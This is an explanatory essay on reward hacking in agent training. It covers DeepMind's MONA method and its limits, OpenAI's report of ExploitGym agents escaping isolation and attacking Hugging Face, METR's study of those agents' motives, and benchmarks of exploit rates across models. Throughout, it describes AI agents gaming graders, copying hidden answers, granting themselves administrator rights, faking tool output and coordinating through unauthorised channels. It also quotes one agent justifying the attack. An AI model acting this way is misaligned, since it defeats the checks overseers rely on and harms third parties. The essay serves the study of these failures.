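A further experiment tested whether MONA works only because its agents never discover the hack. The researchers trained a neural network with PPO, starting from a policy that always blocked the camera. In this small world, at least, MONA removed the hack in about as many training steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs, but the other two were similar.

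### When approval depends on what happened

A developer might replace the overseer's forecast with a measurement by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each action and using the result as the approval. This is almost the same as executed replay, and it would make the approval a more accurate prediction of reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task by training the agent on one step at a time, as before, but scoring each summary by the decision a fixed model made from it. The hack returned as the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed model's decision. Changing only the forbidden characteristic again changed the result.

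The two-step example shows why. Suppose a fixed model writes the program and scores 0.5 on thorough tests and 1.0 on easy ones. Adding those results to the scores for the tests gives totals of 1.3 and 1.7 again. Training counts only one step, but that step's reward now includes the later gain. Step scores based on replay or on how often continuations succeed have the same problem, even if they measure a step's contribution precisely.

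Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast.
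4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary training.

A forecast of the reward can lead an overseer to approve a hack even when nobody has observed the outcome. Traders in a prediction market on the loan agent's reward might notice the hidden information in a summary and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected that score. Filan argues that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees the high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who foresees neither gives the hack no extra approval, and one who understands the hack disapproves of it. Lindner agrees that this could happen with a prediction market but thinks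 it less likely when people judge the plan themselves.

The paper's performance results involve the same trade-off. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. If the approval perfectly forecasts the best achievable reward, the agent earns as much as ordinary training could achieve. But when the reward is flawed, a hack may earn the most, and approval that perfectly forecasts the best achievable reward would then bring the hack back.

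### The 2026 extension

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up the gridworld experiment, using trained models to provide the approval. Heath reran the value-iteration version and confirmed the main PPO comparison from data DeepMind had released. Because Heath didn't repeat the full PPO training, this confirmation isn't an independent replication.

For the new experiments, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves. One predicted whether an attempt would end in the intended behaviour, the other whether it would end in a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best run with this approval counted one move at a time:

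| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval neither hacked nor completed the task in about 88% of attempts. It trained for 1,536 environment steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, so an agent this weak would seldom manage the hack whatever its incentives. Heath attributes the low performance mainly to too little training, but says the classifiers may also have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. With longer training, the agent could learn to do the task properly, or it could start hacking again.

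The learned approval also requires somebody to recognise the hack first, because one of its classifiers learns from examples of the hack. This loses part of MONA's appeal, since DeepMind's experiments were meant to show that an overseer can avoid reinforcing a hack without being able to detect it.

### What a short horizon costs

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, some agents wrote a program that listed the expected answer for each test, which they could do without any preparation in the previous step. The researchers discouraged such programs with a length penalty. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect because one step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer.

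The protection therefore depends on what counts as a step. If a developer treated calls 80 to 160 of the software repair as one step, that step would include both opening the answer file and pasting its contents, and MONA would no longer separate them. Shorter steps avoid this but need more forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately.

MONA also can't teach a useful strategy whose early steps make no sense to the overseer. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake but proved to be brilliant. Filan doubts that this is a good example, because expert commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Judging a move is easier than inventing it, so a panel of experts might have approved move 37. Filan suggests testing the limits by training a Go program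 on a strong amateur's forecasts and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems posed limited risks and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They made an exception where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor isn't fully reliable, because ordinary training against such a monitor can teach an agent to hide what it does.

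Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on long tool-using runs by October 2026, although researchers may have tried similar methods under other names. Training chat models on ratings of single responses is already close to MONA, as Lindner points out, but it doesn't involve a long series of actions. His team first tried more complex coding tasks, hoping for more realistic demonstrations, but the agents of the time explored too few sensible strategies for training to work, with or without MONA. He expected this to be much easier by mid-2025. He suggests that developers let an agent work for an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. In a long repair, an overseer would have to recognise a good diagnosis at call 20 without knowing whether it leads to a working program at call 150.

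## What reports on frontier agents show

In the experiments described so far, researchers could change one part of training and compare the results, but most of these experiments used small models and short tasks. Reports on frontier agents, the most capable ones from the leading developers, cover much larger models and longer runs, but outsiders usually see only what the finished model does. If such an agent breaks a rule, its training failed to prevent that step but didn't necessarily teach it.

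### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

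OpenAI then reviewed the training of the models involved, and its technical report describes training attempts in which a forbidden step earned a reward. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In another, an agent had to make a post on a local test site show a particular time, but its interface did not let it set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, which also earned a positive reward.

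These steps resemble call 90, but the second case is more extreme because the task had no permitted way to pass. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, but any method that raises the expected reward would make a step that turns certain failure into a pass more likely.

OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The models mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems also increased over one of the runs, especially when the expected tools or internet access didn't work.

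Reinforcement would produce an increase during training, but so could other causes. A model that gets better at using computers will find more openings even if training doesn't reward looking for them. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish pass rates for attempts with and without the forbidden step, starting from similar situations. The two rewarded examples show that reinforcement could have happened, but not how much of the increase it explains.

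OpenAI also points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable from unacceptable shortcuts during training. For example, looking through version history is normal engineering unless the history contains the answer.

### Persistence on impossible tasks

The hacking test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. By that count, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

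The models rarely gave up, and they turned to forbidden methods more often as they kept working. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI considers persistence valuable for long tasks but doesn't report rewarding it directly.

A terminal reward can encourage persistence without anyone intending it. Suppose a pass earns 1 and any failure earns 0, including an honest report that the task is impossible. If an agent that keeps going has a 2% chance of passing by some forbidden route, continuing earns 0.02 on average, so training favours it unless the honest report earns more than that or the forbidden pass carries a penalty. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it scores such reports. It says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but can't ensure at the scale of its training that every task is solvable in the intended way.

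If every attempt in a group fails, the group provides no training signal. Impossible tasks therefore become harmful only when an occasional attempt passes by using a forbidden workaround, because every passing attempt in the group then used one.

### What METR found about motive

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined why 100 agents had joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI system labelled the reasons the agents gave, and an agent could have several:

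| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions in its account. The two accounts are compatible, since most agents gave both reasons. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, which had taken part in the incident itself.

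The agents took an interest in the scorer because they mistakenly believed that a grader would check their transcripts for the intended method. They had drawn this conclusion from the paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They had worked out how to generate the correct answer for any task, so they could have passed by submitting it. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the grader they expected. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% succeeded in faking some tool output, in what appeared to be small tests.

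This is a warning about process rewards, because the agents expected someone to judge their steps and responded by trying to falsify the evidence. Many of them had impossible tasks, so there was no honest alternative for a process reward to encourage. An agent that could complete its task by permitted means might respond differently, but a developer who scores steps still needs a record that the agent can't alter. OpenAI says the tampering it observed never affected the logs that its graders and monitors used.

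Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. A reward that depends only on an agent's own result wouldn't normally favour this, though some of these agents already expected to fail. One researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate could explain why they followed each other's requests, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover investigating that or how the behaviour arose during training. The team could not query the main model, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the published text.

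METR discusses training as one possible explanation for why the agents tried to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a grader might read their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, so the agents may have learned during training that graders ignore it. They could also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge about such graders. The transcripts fit any of these explanations.

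### Measuring exploits across models

The Hugging Face incident involved two models and an unusual test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models the same tasks, such as tracing a fault through log files or making a program faster. In the independent version, each task stands alone. In the chained version, an agent completes two to seven tasks in a row and needs the output of each one for the next.

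Fixed rules search the record of each run for exploits, such as reading the grader's private files or inventing an intermediate result. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the prediction model, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures, which passed the visible check. Thaman manually reviewed 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

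Exploit rates on the standard tasks ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Harder versions kept the same opportunities to cheat but required more honest work:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate of cheating was higher on the harder tasks for all 13 models. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. Training is likely to reinforce cheating most on tasks that honest attempts seldom solve, so a learned habit could produce this pattern. But a model that compares possible approaches during the task would also be more likely to take the shortcut when honest work is harder.

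Changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files and checking each step, reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The average success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Blocking exploits was also very effective in the experiments with protected tests.

### Chain length

Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks rather than the length of the chain. The fifth task is always the first with a hidden check that the agent can't run for itself, so the length of the chain and the kind of check change at the same point. Putting the hidden check in the second task of some chains would separate their effects.

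A longer chain also gives an agent more chances to cheat. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%, which is what five independent tasks would produce if each had an exploit rate of about 1.7%. With five chains per length for each model, there were 65 chains of length five, and 8.1% of 65 is about five. That is too few to determine the shape of the curve. Even the longest chains are also probably much shorter than a 200-call software repair.

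### Two models with the same starting point

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. After that, V3 learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points higher in each of the four kinds of task. The 95% intervals for the overall rates are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero.

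The comparison rules out two common explanations for the gap, differences in model design and in pretraining text. The gap must then come from later training or from chance, and chance is unlikely with a gap this large. Thaman calls this strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning goes with more reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, calls the same comparison only "suggestive".

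The more cautious description is better for questions about cause, because DeepSeek changed all of the later training rather than one part of it. R1-Zero may cheat more because rewards reinforced cheating, or because it never imitated the examples that taught V3 how to behave.

We can learn even less about credit assignment from the pair, because the two models don't differ only in how the same rewards were spread over the steps. To isolate the effect of credit assignment, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same terminal reward, using uniform credit for one and step-level credit for the other. According to the mathematics, both copies will learn a forbidden step if it helps attempts pass, though perhaps at different speeds.

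Other model families show a similar pattern. Among OpenAI's models, the exploit rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and between 6.8% and 11.8% for four models trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning. But these models differ in many other ways. The Claude 4.5 models were also trained with reinforcement learning, yet had no exploits on standard tasks. So reinforcement learning doesn't produce a fixed rate of cheating. The rate probably depends a great deal on what developers reward and what else they train on.

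### Newer models

The newest model Thaman tested is Claude Opus 4.5, which is several generations old by October 2026. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers a wider variety of tasks and also finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models exploit flawed instructions or scoring substantially more. All the frontier models it tested did this to some extent, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often.

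*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6 Flash. Each model had three attempts to work out a fix for each of 20 difficult problems in three large software projects. Gui had removed all later versions of the code, blocked the internet and made the files read-only, so the models had no existing answer to find.

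Nearly every model searched for one anyway. The agents typically began honestly, got stuck, and then looked through the project's history for the official fix. Some went on to search deleted records or the whole computer for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. Such searches were rare on the easier problems.

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. Developers often build these environments by resetting a real project to an earlier date, which can leave the later fix in the project's history. An agent that finds the fix passes the tests, so a terminal reward would reinforce the search. Different models used similar commands, which fits this explanation, but this could also be because there are few ways to search a project's history. Gui worked from the finished models' transcripts, which can't show whether the same commands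 earned rewards during training.

Some commands that Gui places in the most serious category also have ordinary uses. For example, an honest agent might need to query installed packages for at least two of the 20 tasks, one about an Arch Linux package and another about linking to a software library. The searches for deleted commits are clearer evidence, since they have little use except to recover a hidden fix.

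### What developers disclose about rewards

OpenAI discloses that some training attempts in which the model cheated received positive rewards. In its discussion of alignment, OpenAI doesn't say whether it gave the reward only at the end, gave every step equal credit, or also scored individual steps. It says there that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it doesn't say whether it discarded the attempts that had already used them.

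OpenAI has more specific plans for adding judgements of behaviour. It intends to use "alignment reward models" across its reinforcement learning to identify and discourage unsafe or misaligned behaviour. It doesn't say whether these models would score single steps, as a form of process reward, or the finished attempt, as a whole-attempt penalty. Separate monitors will read the agents' reasoning and actions during training and alert staff, who can stop a run. This prevents further reinforcement but doesn't undo earlier updates.

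Other companies have published exact rules in a few cases, such as NVIDIA's penalty for malformed tool calls and Amazon Web Services' penalties for filler. These rules come from research set-ups, and the companies' commercial models may not use them.

For most frontier models, the studies discussed here provide no comparable information. Thaman used the DeepSeek pair because it was the only one with model files and training documents that he could verify directly. Gui infers from the behaviour of GLM, Kimi, MiMo and Claude models how they learned, but that behaviour doesn't show whether their developers used terminal rewards alone, scored individual steps, penalised cheating or discarded attempts that involved cheating.

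### Three explanations for the same step

Suppose a deployed agent opens an answer file. Training may have reinforced that kind of step directly. The agent may have carried it over from another skill, such as searching thoroughly for information. Or it may have worked out during the task that the file would help, without any training that favoured cheating. These explanations lead to different predictions:

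| Evidence | Reinforced in training | Carried over from another skill | Reasoned out on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Similar steps raised the pass rate | The related skill raised it | No earlier reward is necessary |
| Tests of copies saved during training | The step spreads after attempts that use it pass | It spreads along with the other skill | It appears once the model can see that it would help |
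| Retraining without rewards for cheating | The step becomes much rarer | It remains while training rewards the other skill | It remains |
| Telling the agent that the file holds no answers | It often opens the file anyway | It may still open it | It usually stops |

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in coding environments they knew the models could cheat. Both models learned to cheat, and the tendency carried over to new environments with a different structure. An agent can therefore cheat in an environment where cheating never earned it a reward, because cheating earned it a reward in another.

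EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that a model's ability to find exploits doesn't by itself explain how often it uses them. After training on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of 13 new kinds when the researchers told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in less than 5%.

During the Hugging Face incident, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Reasoning like this fits the third explanation, but training can also reinforce the habit of reasoning this way, and a model's written reasons don't always match what caused its action. Among the models in Thaman's study whose reasoning was visible, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification.

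After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how likely a model is to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the likelihood can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The behaviour can therefore depend heavily on the situation, which is consistent with the model reasoning on the spot. But a reinforced habit could vary in the same way if the model learned it under the plainer instructions used in research.

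The explanations can also apply in sequence, because the model must first take a step for some other reason before training can reinforce it. OpenAI describes such a sequence for the message boards. It had trained agents to work together through an official tool, and it believes this led some of them to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. Training then reinforced the use of those channels.

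During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Reinforcement would produce this pattern if shared data helped attempts pass and other messages made no difference. To confirm this explanation, OpenAI would need to compare pass rates with and without the shared data, or retrain a saved copy of the model without rewarding the use of that data. Outsiders can't run either test, and OpenAI told METR that it has deactivated the main model and that its own researchers can no longer access it.
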